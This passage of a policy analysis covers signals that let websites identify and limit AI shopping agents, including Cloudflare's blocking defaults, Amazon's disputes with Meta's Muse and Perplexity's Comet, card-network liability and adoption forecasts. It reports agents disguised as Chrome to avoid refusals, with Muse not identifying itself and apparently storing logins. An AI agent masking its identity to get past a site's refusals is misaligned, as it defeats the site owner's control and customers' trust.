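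Loosemore recommends spending caps, repeat confirmations, receipts and a way to undo the result. The caps and confirmations protect a shop even when it can't tell that an agent is involved. For example, a shop might accept orders totalling up to £100 a day to the customer's usual address and allow an hour to cancel them. For gift cards or a new address, it could require confirmation on the customer's phone, because an agent could click a confirmation button in the browser. An agent hijacked in the customer's browser could then order at most £100 of goods a day, delivered to the customer's usual address.

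These limits also inconvenience people who shop for themselves, and too many confirmations would teach customers to approve them by habit. Some actions also can't be undone. A customer can return shoes, but an application for benefits may permanently expose private medical details. Loosemore thinks payments show that signed permissions and limits can work together, but doesn't know whether the approach will suit benefits, health or housing.

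A shop could also combine the two by skipping the phone confirmation when an order comes with a valid mandate that covers it. Agent companies would then have a reason to support mandates, because their customers would face fewer interruptions.

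## Who can require agents to carry or obey these signals?

A shop that skips a confirmation step for orders with a mandate gives agent companies a small reason to support mandates. Larger companies can give them stronger reasons. Google's bulk-sender rules worked because Gmail could refuse mail from senders who ignored them. AI agents similarly depend on the networks that carry websites' traffic, large retailers and card companies. So far, Cloudflare and a few retailers have refused the most agents. Courts and legislators have done less, and their decisions mostly concern AI training or hacking rather than shopping.

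### Cloudflare's defaults

Roughly one in five websites use Cloudflare's network, and Cloudflare can refuse a request before it reaches any of them. It began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains in July 2025. That December, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, told *Wired* that it had refused 416 billion requests from AI bots since July. One persistent crawler can produce millions of refusals, so the figure doesn't show how many operators changed their behavior.

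In July, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. The agent class covers programs that act for a person in real time, including the fetchers behind chatbots. A site owner can block each class everywhere, only on pages with ads, or nowhere. From 15 September, Cloudflare planned to block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with ads on new domains. Search Engine Journal reported that free customers who had never changed their settings would move to the same defaults.

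Cloudflare may have softened its plan to judge a crawler with several purposes by the strictest rule that applied, under which blocking training would also have blocked Googlebot. According to BlazeCommerce's *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a vendor's FAQ, Cloudflare instead added a setting that refuses training crawlers such as GPTBot but lets Googlebot keep crawling for search. Owners can still block Googlebot by choosing the stricter setting. If this account is right, even Cloudflare hesitated to cut its customers off from Google by default.

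A default block also works only on agents that Cloudflare recognises. Wang and colleagues tested seven agents, and Cloudflare's free controls fully stopped only one.

Cloudflare's "verified" status no longer guarantees a bot access. Chowdhury explains that Cloudflare can withdraw the status from a bot that abuses a site's content signals, and won't give it to bots that reproduce content in full. Losing the status could affect a bot's access to a large part of the web, a much heavier penalty than one site could impose.

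Cloudflare has also tried charging crawlers. Under Pay Per Crawl, in private testing since July 2025, a site can set a price for each identified crawler. When the crawler requests a page, it receives the price with the little-used error code 402, "Payment Required". If it agrees to pay, Cloudflare collects the money for the publisher. Crawlers that pass as ordinary browsers aren't charged. In July 2026 Cloudflare began experimenting with payment each time content appears in an answer, because the number of pages fetched is a poor measure of their value.

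In November Cloudflare addressed agents that run on their operators' servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Its "Intermediation Principle" holds that users and sites should keep the same business relationship and security responsibilities when an agent comes between them. This means a site should be able to recognise returning customers and ban abusive ones through the agent. The Hashed User ID is a first step towards this.

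Cloudflare argues that sites will soon have no alternative, because they can't block agents once agents make up most of their traffic. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gave no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when it would overtake human browsing. The proposals also deal mainly with hosted agents, and separately with agents in a customer's own browser, which sites find hardest to recognise.

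### Retailers that refuse agents themselves

Amazon can block an agent without Cloudflare's help. On 20 September 2026 it blocked Meta's agent, Muse, and users began to see a popup about an "unauthorized AI agent". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

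Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, points out that Amazon could not use robots.txt to block Muse because the agent sent no name that Amazon could list in the file. Amazon relied instead on its Conditions of Use, which its customers had accepted, and evidently recognised the agent some other way.

Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October, three weeks after the block. The timing suggests that the dispute had some influence, but Meta has not explained the change and may have planned it earlier. Signing did not guarantee Muse access to other sites. By 12 November, eBay was also blocking it at least some of the time (Apetrei, 2026, *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse*).

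eBay's user agreement prohibits agents that place orders without human review, much like the rule in the example shop's permission file. But the block also stopped a customer who had used Muse for weeks only to compile a daily list of watches for sale. In some cases Muse then sent users to other sites that copied eBay's listings. A refusal that can't distinguish searching from buying costs eBay visits that it might have wanted.

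Other sellers have made the opposite choice. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). Shopify's and Amazon's business models may explain the difference. Shopify benefits when its merchants sell more, however buyers arrive. Amazon told reporters that agents bypass the personalised suggestions on its pages, and it has its own shopping assistant to promote.

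### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon has also tested whether the law will force an agent to identify itself. Its terms require agents to do so, for example in the user-agent string, and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity's Comet browser shopped from inside customers' accounts without identifying itself. In an October letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome.

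Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order.

The decision in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. When a customer asks Comet's assistant to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions. The customer's browser makes every request to Amazon. Judge Milan Smith (2026) therefore concluded that the customer accesses the store and that the assistant is a tool. The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because it might expose ordinary shoppers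 to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court. The ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service and doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. Manic seems to go too far in treating the hacking law as no longer available against Muse. Muse works from a cloud computer, so Meta's servers may contact Amazon directly, which Perplexity's servers did not do according to the court record.

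MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the appeals court turned down another request from Amazon on 10 September. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. One weakness of the contract claims is that the customers accepted Amazon's terms, and a store won't want to sue its customers. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would probably have to show that the company accepted the terms itself or wrongly led customers to break them.

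### Card networks and disputed orders

Visa and Mastercard could require signals from agents without blocking anyone, by deciding who pays when an order goes wrong. If a cardholder says an online payment was fraudulent, the shop usually loses the money. If the customer's bank confirmed the buyer's identity during checkout, for instance through its phone app, the bank normally takes the loss instead.

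Card networks have used liability rules to encourage adoption before. In October 2015, they made US shops that could not read chip cards liable for certain counterfeit-card fraud that banks had previously covered, but they did not ban the old terminals. Visa counted about 392,000 US shop locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and more than 3 million by the end of 2018.

A comparable rule for agents might protect a shop from the loss only if it receives a valid mandate. Neither network appears to have announced such a rule. The FIDO Alliance is developing specifications that could supply a standard record for one, but agents still make so few purchases that the networks have little fraud data to base a rule on.

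In the US, a credit card payment counts as unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A customer who gives an agent a card has granted some authority, and it isn't settled who bears the loss if the agent buys the £120 shoes despite being told to stay under £90. European rules generally require a bank to tie the customer's approval of an online payment to a particular amount and payee, which is hard to reconcile with a mandate that approves any price up to a limit.

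### Agent developers and browser makers

The company that builds an agent can make it obey a signal more reliably than any website can. Software around the model can block a click. A browser with a built-in assistant can detect whether the person or the assistant is controlling the page, so it could add a header to every request the assistant makes.

Perplexity's dispute with Amazon shows why a developer might choose not to identify its agent. Sending an identifying user agent would have let Amazon block the assistant, and Amazon's terms would have kept even an agent that identified itself out of customers' accounts, so identification offered Perplexity no benefit. The developers' joint promise on AI training was easier to make because they lose some data but their products can still complete a customer's task.

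### Laws on machine-readable refusals

In the United States, a site can't count on the courts to enforce its robots.txt file. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI broke a law against circumventing technical locks on copyrighted work when it ignored the publisher's robots.txt file. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim in December 2025, comparing robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Ziff Davis could still pursue claims that OpenAI infringed its copyright by copying its articles.

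EU law gives some refusals more force. The 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has reserved that right in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable statement for material online. Owners can't opt out of a separate exception for scientific research.

Two European rulings depended partly on how rightsholders had refused permission to copy. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that publishers had not reserved their rights against a news-monitoring service, because their robots.txt files barred only a few named AI crawlers. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court held that a photo agency's ban on automated copying, written in ordinary language, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when the nonprofit LAION downloaded one of the agency's pictures for an AI dataset. A publisher that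 wants legal protection therefore needs a general rule in a format that crawlers of the time can process.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code helps companies show compliance and commits signatories to obeying robots.txt when they crawl for training data. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

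None of this helps a shop that wants customers to approve their agents' orders, because placing an order isn't text and data mining. California gives legal force to a browser's request not to sell personal data, but no US state appears to have done the same for a site's instructions to agents. The closest American model may be the federal BOTS Act of 2016, which prohibits bypassing the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. The act protects limits that sellers already enforce with technology, so a plain text file would probably not qualify.

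Standards bodies can't require anyone to carry or obey these signals. Flanagan (2026) explains in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that the IETF's AI Preferences group has left enforcement and the authentication of crawlers out of its work. NIST's guidance, including any that comes from its agent identity project, is voluntary for private companies. Governments could still require such standards in their own contracts and services, much as the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to reject forged email.

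### Objections to enforcement by gatekeepers

Many website owners never change a default, so Cloudflare's default settings can determine what agents may read on sites whose owners have no view. Cloudflare also sells the tools for charging and blocking agents. In Cloudflare's defense, owners can choose other settings, and non-paying customers now have controls that few of them could have built. But most of the available enforcement requires a site to route its traffic through a company like Cloudflare. Chowdhury designed terms.txt partly to avoid this dependence.

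Small developers have a related complaint about the entry requirements for Cloudflare's programme, which Agent Community calls both quality control and gatekeeping. One remedy is to rely on an established company for identity. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agent developers, has worked with Cloudflare to give its customers' agents a signed identity. A small developer can avoid running its own signing system this way, but may share a reputation with the provider's worst customer. This also does little for an open-source agent on somebody's laptop. Broad rules can exclude harmless programs too. Chowdhury cites researchers who audited 14,000 domains and warned that publishers reacting to commercial AI crawlers were also shutting out archives and academic projects.

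Remedies for the concentration of power may make privacy harder to protect. sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises an argument from Cloudflare that a system for limiting abuse can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. For example, one trusted company could issue anonymous passes and stop giving them to people who misbehave, but everyone would then depend on that company. Without it, sites could hold people accountable by recognising them from visit to visit, but those people would lose their anonymity.

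Chowdhury proposes reducing the damage by giving each site a different pseudonym for the same person. A site could still ban an abusive account, but two sites couldn't use the pseudonyms to match their records. The company that issues the pseudonyms could still link them all, and the requests themselves may still contain clues to the person's identity, such as a delivery address.

The last objection is that sites shouldn't decide what software their customers use. Customer Experience Dive quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", and the Ninth Circuit thought that an injunction would impair consumer choice. Some people also need an agent to navigate websites because of a disability, as Flanagan notes. If their agents had to announce themselves, a site that refused agents would refuse these users too.

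Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits Muse, a service that Meta runs, better than an assistant in the customer's own browser. Shops have fair reasons to refuse some agents, since an agent can send requests far faster than a person and may expose passwords. Those reasons justify speed limits or a confirmation before payment more easily than a ban on every agent that identifies itself.

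## Will identity and permission signals for agents spread?

Cloudflare, the large retailers and the card networks could each refuse agents that lack a signal, but so far they have rarely required one. A forecast therefore has to start with why a developer or website might adopt one anyway. Most of the theory of adoption comes from research on earlier internet protocols.

### Why the first adopters are hard to win

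Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model each user as deciding independently, adopting once the benefit, given who has already adopted, exceeds the cost. The benefit of most security technology grows as others join, while the cost stays roughly the same. Adoption can therefore fail to start even when everyone would gain if everyone adopted, because the cost to the first users would exceed their benefit. The tipping point is the share of users who must have adopted for the benefit to overtake the cost.

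Authentication has an extra problem, because a missing signature proves little while many honest senders don't sign. Ozment and Schechter concluded that receivers need a secure way to learn which senders always sign, and they hoped DNSSEC would provide it. DNSSEC is still rare in .com, but a DMARC "reject" policy does much the same job for email through ordinary DNS records. Web Bot Auth does not yet have an equivalent.

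Researchers list six ways to get a technology past the tipping point for adoption. An authority can require everyone to adopt it, or only enough users to tip the rest. Designers can bundle it with something people already want, or make it useful inside a single large organisation. Groups can agree to adopt it together, and a sponsor can pay part of the cost. Adoption can stall when only some users are required to adopt. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but in 2006 the whole web had fewer than 300,000 server certificates, compared with 40 million .com domains.

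Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, compared eight case studies for the Internet Architecture Board. They found that what mattered most to a protocol's early success was meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters even if the rest of the internet never joined. Technical quality mattered little at first. WEP, an early encryption method for Wi-Fi, spread despite serious flaws because anyone who ran a wireless network could switch it on and benefit alone. Multicast between networks, which saves bandwidth by sending one stream to many receivers, failed, as it needed support from every router along the way.

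*Towards an Agent-First Web* proposes a header that carries a delegation token, and argues that it can be adopted gradually because servers that don't understand it will carry on as before. The header is therefore harmless to send, but it doesn't meet Thaler and Aboba's test, because an agent gains nothing from sending it until servers act on it.

### A rule for adoption

A simple rule captures most of this. A party adopts a signal when

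V + N + (r × L) > C

V is the private benefit, which the adopter gets whatever others do. N is the benefit from others' adoption. L is what the adopter would lose if everybody refused it, r is how much the signal lowers the chance of refusal, and C is the cost.

For agents, r can be negative, because as more sites check agents' signatures, more sites can identify an agent and turn it away. Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit never shrinks as more people adopt, which is reasonable for encryption.

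*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* gives some idea of the size of r. In October 2026, 21% of 4,705 popular sites refused a program that called itself ChatGPT-User but served the same program when it called itself Chrome. For Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent, it was 18%. Anthropic's real fetcher then retrieved 77% of 180 pages that had refused the imitation. If that rate held across all the sites, proof of identity would cut refusals from about 18% to about 4%.

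The real fetcher's published address range probably explains this, so a company with its own addresses may gain little more by signing. Programs can also get through by disguising themselves. In a smaller sample, 61% of the refusals a program received under AI names disappeared when it claimed to be Chrome. Signing is therefore most useful to developers who rent their addresses and don't want to disguise their programs.

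The table applies the rule to invented figures for one year.

| | Large developer signs its requests | Same developer, if retailers use signatures to refuse it | Small shop writes a permission file by hand | Same shop, if its software writes the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private benefit (V) | £0.2m | £0.2m | £5 | £5 |
| Benefit from others' adoption (N) | £0.3m | £0.3m | £10 | £10 |
| Cut in chance of refusal (r) | 0.5 points | −1 point | 0 | 0 |
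| Loss if everybody refused (L) | £500m | £500m | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| r × L | £2.5m | −£5m | £0 | £0 |
| Total benefit | £3m | −£4.5m | £15 | £15 |
| Cost (C) | £2m | £2m | £50 | £2 |
| Adopts? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The developer breaks even when signing cuts refusals by 0.3 percentage points, so a few large retailers could change its decision. Automating the file would be enough to get the shop to publish it. A penalty would also work. If assistants that bring 10% of the shop's possible orders from agents skipped shops without the file, r × L would be £100 and the shop would write the file by hand.

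The rule also fits DMARC. Publishing a bare "p=none" record takes minutes and meets Google's requirement, so bulk senders do it. Moving to "reject" is much riskier because genuine mail may disappear, and it doesn't make Google less likely to refuse a sender's mail, because Google accepts "none". Publishing a signal and enforcing it have different risks and benefits, so they need separate forecasts.

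### What an S-curve would have predicted for DMARC

Forecasters often fit an S-shaped curve to early adoption data. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) grow by the same factor every year.

The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, extends the logistic model to include people who adopt without waiting for others. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already joined, the share joining per year is (p + qF) × (1 − F), where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. With p at 0.01 a year and q at 0.5, a signal gains 1% of its eventual adopters a year at the start and 13% a year at the halfway point. If p is zero, the Bass curve becomes the logistic one.

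DMARC allows a test. Earlier researchers found it at 1.1% of the top million domains in April 2015, and Hu and Wang found it at 5.1% in January 2018. A forecaster with only those two points could have calculated:

1. The odds in April 2015 were 1.1 / 98.9 = 0.0111.
2. The odds in January 2018 were 5.1 / 94.9 = 0.0537.
3. They grew by a factor of 4.83 in 2.75 years, or 1.773 a year.
4. July 2026 came 8.5 years later, and 1.773 to the power of 8.5 is about 130.
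5. The predicted odds are 0.0537 × 130, or about 7 to 1, which is a share of about 87%.

Berezin counted 46% in July 2026. The curve had passed that level in late 2022, more than three and a half years too early.

The list of domains changed from Alexa to Tranco in between, but this can't explain a 41-point gap. Even among the thousand most popular domains, Chenard found DMARC on only 72.3% in August 2026. The 2024 rules for bulk senders also raised adoption, so without them the forecast would probably have missed by more.

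The logistic curve failed because it assumed that every domain would eventually adopt. Curves with lower ceilings pass through the same two points just as exactly:

| Assumption | Forecast for July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Logistic curve, everyone eventually adopts | 87% |
| Logistic curve, half eventually adopt | 47% |
| Logistic curve, 30% eventually adopt | 29% |
| Straight line | 17% |

The curve with a 50% ceiling is almost right, but nobody had a reason to choose that ceiling in 2018. Early data can show how fast a signal is growing while revealing almost nothing about where it will stop. The Bass model has the same weakness and requires estimating one more number.

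Curves can also underestimate adoption. A curve fitted to the 2006 certificate count would have suggested that HTTPS had little future outside shops and banks. It could not have accounted for the free automated certificates and browser warnings that came a decade later. Thaler and Aboba advise waiting five to ten years before calling a protocol a failure, and HTTPS needed longer than that.

There is even less data on agent signals. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison) reported Cloudflare's scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, after removing redirects, ad servers and similar sites. webhosting.today covered the results in April 2026 in *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness*. About 78% of the sites had a robots.txt file and 4% had Content Signals. Two formats that describe a site's tools and programming interfaces together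 appeared on fewer than 15 sites.

Suppose Content Signals reached 8% by April 2027. For April 2031, a logistic curve with no ceiling below 100% would then predict 62%, a straight line 24%, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 15% would predict 15%. A forecast from such data would range from 15% to 62%, which is too wide to be of much use.

### Scoring the old signals and the new ones

Comparing the conditions a signal faces with those that earlier signals faced avoids guessing a ceiling. The table scores each signal from 0 to 2 on four factors, where 2 favours adoption:

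- **Cost:** 2 for minutes of work and little risk, 0 for a serious risk to mail, visitors or income, or for changes that many companies must make together.
- **Automation:** 2 if software or an intermediary does the work for most adopters.
- **First adopter:** 2 if whoever does the work clearly gains before others join.
- **Enforcer:** 2 if a gatekeeper refuses those without the signal, 1 if one could but rarely does, or if it acts only in some cases.

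| Signal | Cost | Automation | First adopter | Enforcer | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, since 2015 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Nearly all public page loads |
| ads.txt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 62% of sites with auctioned ads, 2019 |
| DNSSEC in .nl | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | More than half of domains |
| RPKI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | More than half of IPv4 routes, 2024 |
| DMARC, any record | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 46% of the top million, 2026 |
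| Global Privacy Control, sites that record it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | About 15% demonstrably did, 2024 |
| DMARC, enforcing policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 21.5% of the top million, 2026 |
| DNSSEC in .com | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | About 4%, 2024 |
| **Signed identity, agents on operators' servers** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | |
| **Signed identity, agents in the user's browser** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Shared AI training opt-out** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | |
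| **agent-permissions.json** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | |
| **Signed purchase mandates** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | |

The old signals' scores match their outcomes fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because the outcomes were already known when the scores were assigned. The populations also differ, and nothing justifies weighting the four factors equally. The scores are better for ranking the new signals than for predicting percentages.

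Every agent signal scores low in the enforcer column. Enforcement still depends on intermediaries such as Cloudflare. Chowdhury notes that the open standards either verify identity without stating terms or state preferences without enforcing them.

### Usability, incentives or mandates?

IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* argues that security protocols fail mainly for nontechnical reasons, including misjudged risks, unmet user needs, poor economics and poor usability. People who accept this still disagree about which reason matters most.

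HTTPS is the best evidence that usability affects adoption. Free certificates existed for years before automated ones, but small sites switched to HTTPS in large numbers only once software handled the certificates. Usability explains DMARC adoption less well. Changing a DMARC policy from "none" to "reject" means editing one word, and the hard part is finding every department and supplier that sends mail for the organization.

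The case for incentives comes partly from Hu and colleagues, who adapted Ozment and Schechter's model after questioning nine email administrators. For a domain that handles mail, unauthenticated senders cause less trouble as others adopt, so a tipping point can exist. For a domain that handles no mail, such as office.com in 2018, the cost and benefit stay the same however many others adopt, so their adoption won't persuade its owner. Hu and colleagues drew the cost and benefit curves to illustrate this argument and did not estimate them. But Chenard later found that popular domains with mail servers publish DMARC more often than those without, which fits the argument. A small shop deciding whether to publish a permission file is in a similar position to office.com, because other shops' files don't help it unless they lead agent makers to read such files.

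The clearest single result came from a mandate, a federal order that moved most agencies' domains to "reject" within a year. Anyone could check those domains from outside. Compliance with the law on signed phone calls was harder to check, and almost seven years after Congress passed that law, nearly half of calls still arrive unsigned.

The adoption rule can fit all three explanations, since easier tools lower C, better incentives raise V or N, and mandates raise r × L. Because almost any result would fit the rule, it is convenient for explaining adoption after the fact but weaker as a theory.

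Some flags have spread quickly without anyone enforcing them. Developers proposed llms.txt, the file that summarises a site for language models, in September 2024. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found it on 17% of 6,648 popular domains two years later. About 70 of the sites used the file to tell models how to describe them, which of their pages to prefer or which products to recommend, so the likely motive is a better place in AI answers. Chowdhury cites another case, in which robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost nothing in April 2023 to covering more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in three training datasets by April 2024. A flag that is easy to add can spread within a year or two if publishers expect to benefit from it, though neither figure shows that anyone obeys these flags.

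### How agents differ from email

Hundreds of thousands of domain owners had to decide separately about DMARC, but a few companies run most of the well-known agents, and each can update its software centrally. Meta alone sends about a sixth of verified bots' requests. Adoption of signed identity will therefore probably move in jumps, when a large company changes its mind, rather than smoothly.

Honest email senders nearly always gain from being recognised, but honest agents may not, because some sites refuse agents they recognise. Among the popular sites behind Cloudflare, 27% refused a program named ChatGPT-User, while 0.9% refused a bot with an unknown name. Agents can also pass as people, since shops have to accept unsigned visits from people.

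Automation could be much faster this time. For each missing standard, Cloudflare's scanning tool gives site owners a prompt to hand to a coding agent. Marro and colleagues likewise rely on agent software to check permission files by default, but developers gain little from that until many sites publish them, and N in the rule is close to zero today.

### Forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities below are judgements based on the scores and the companies' announcements so far, not results of a formula. "Compliance" means the party reading a signal promises to follow it. "Enforcement" means there is a consequence for a missing, invalid or disobeyed signal, or for a payment made without a signal.

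| Signal | Stage | Forecast | By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator identity | Publication | At least four of OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta and Anthropic document that they sign some agent requests | 2027 | 85% |
| Operator identity | Publication | Cloudflare or a similar network reports that signatures cover over half of verified bots' requests | 2028 | 15% |
| Operator identity | Enforcement | Cloudflare, by default, refuses unsigned requests that use the name of at least one major agent | 2028 | 30% |
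| Site files | Publication | Cloudflare's public chart shows Content Signals on at least 10% of scanned domains | 2027 | 40% |
| Site files | Publication | A scan finds agent-permissions.json on at least 1% of the 100,000 most popular domains | 2028 | 5% |
| Site files | Compliance | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all document that they honour the shared training opt-out | 2027 | 70% |
| Site files | Compliance | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta documents that its agent obeys site files limiting purchases or other actions | 2028 | 15% |
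| Site files | Enforcement | Cloudflare names a large AI company whose bot lost verified status for ignoring Content Signals | 2028 | 25% |
| Delegation credentials | Publication | The FIDO Alliance publishes a finished specification for signed payment permissions | 2027 | 65% |
| Delegation credentials | Publication | Visa or Mastercard reports signed permissions on at least 1% of its online transactions | 2028 | 5% |
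| Delegation credentials | Enforcement | Visa or Mastercard announces that a shop with a valid signed permission won't bear certain losses it would otherwise bear | 2028 | 40% |

If the probabilities are about right, roughly four of the eleven forecasts should come true.

The first identity forecast is almost certain to come true, because three of the five companies already document signing and Meta has begun signing without announcing it. Its probability would fall if a company stopped signing because doing so led more shops to block it. The forecast for half of all requests is low because search crawlers make up much of verified traffic, and sites can already recognise them by IP address. Its probability would at least double if Google decided to sign Googlebot's requests. Default refusal depends on operators signing all their requests. An addition to Web Bot Auth that let operators announce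 that they do so, as DMARC's "reject" does for email, would raise the default refusal forecast to about 50%, while a long outage of a major operator's keys would lower it.

Content Signals could pass 10% quickly if Cloudflare added the line for more of its customers by default. The shared training opt-out makes this less likely, because it does part of the same job and four large companies back it. Those companies have already promised to honour it, so the main risk to the 70% forecast is that they delay or that one of them backs out. The 5% forecast for agent-permissions.json could prove wrong if one large shop platform published the file for its merchants, since only 1,000 domains need to have it. Agents would be much more likely to obey such files if a browser maker built the check into its assistant. Cloudflare could punish a bot for ignoring Content Signals at any time, but naming a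 large company would invite a public dispute. A well-documented violation would make Cloudflare more likely to act.

Both card networks help lead the FIDO work, so a finished specification is more likely than not, although standards groups often miss their dates. A public split between Google's and Mastercard's designs would lower the 65% estimate. The volume forecast is harder to meet, because agents were involved in 0.4% of online purchases in the research Mastercard cited in July. Even if half of agents' purchases carried a signed permission, agents would need to be involved in 2% of online purchases, five times that share, for signed permissions to reach the 1% in the forecast. The networks could announce a liability rule well before then, as they did for chip cards when few US shops could read them. A rise in disputed orders from agents would make such a rule more likely, but it would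 become less likely if a court or regulator put those losses on the agent's developer, because shops would need the networks' protection less.
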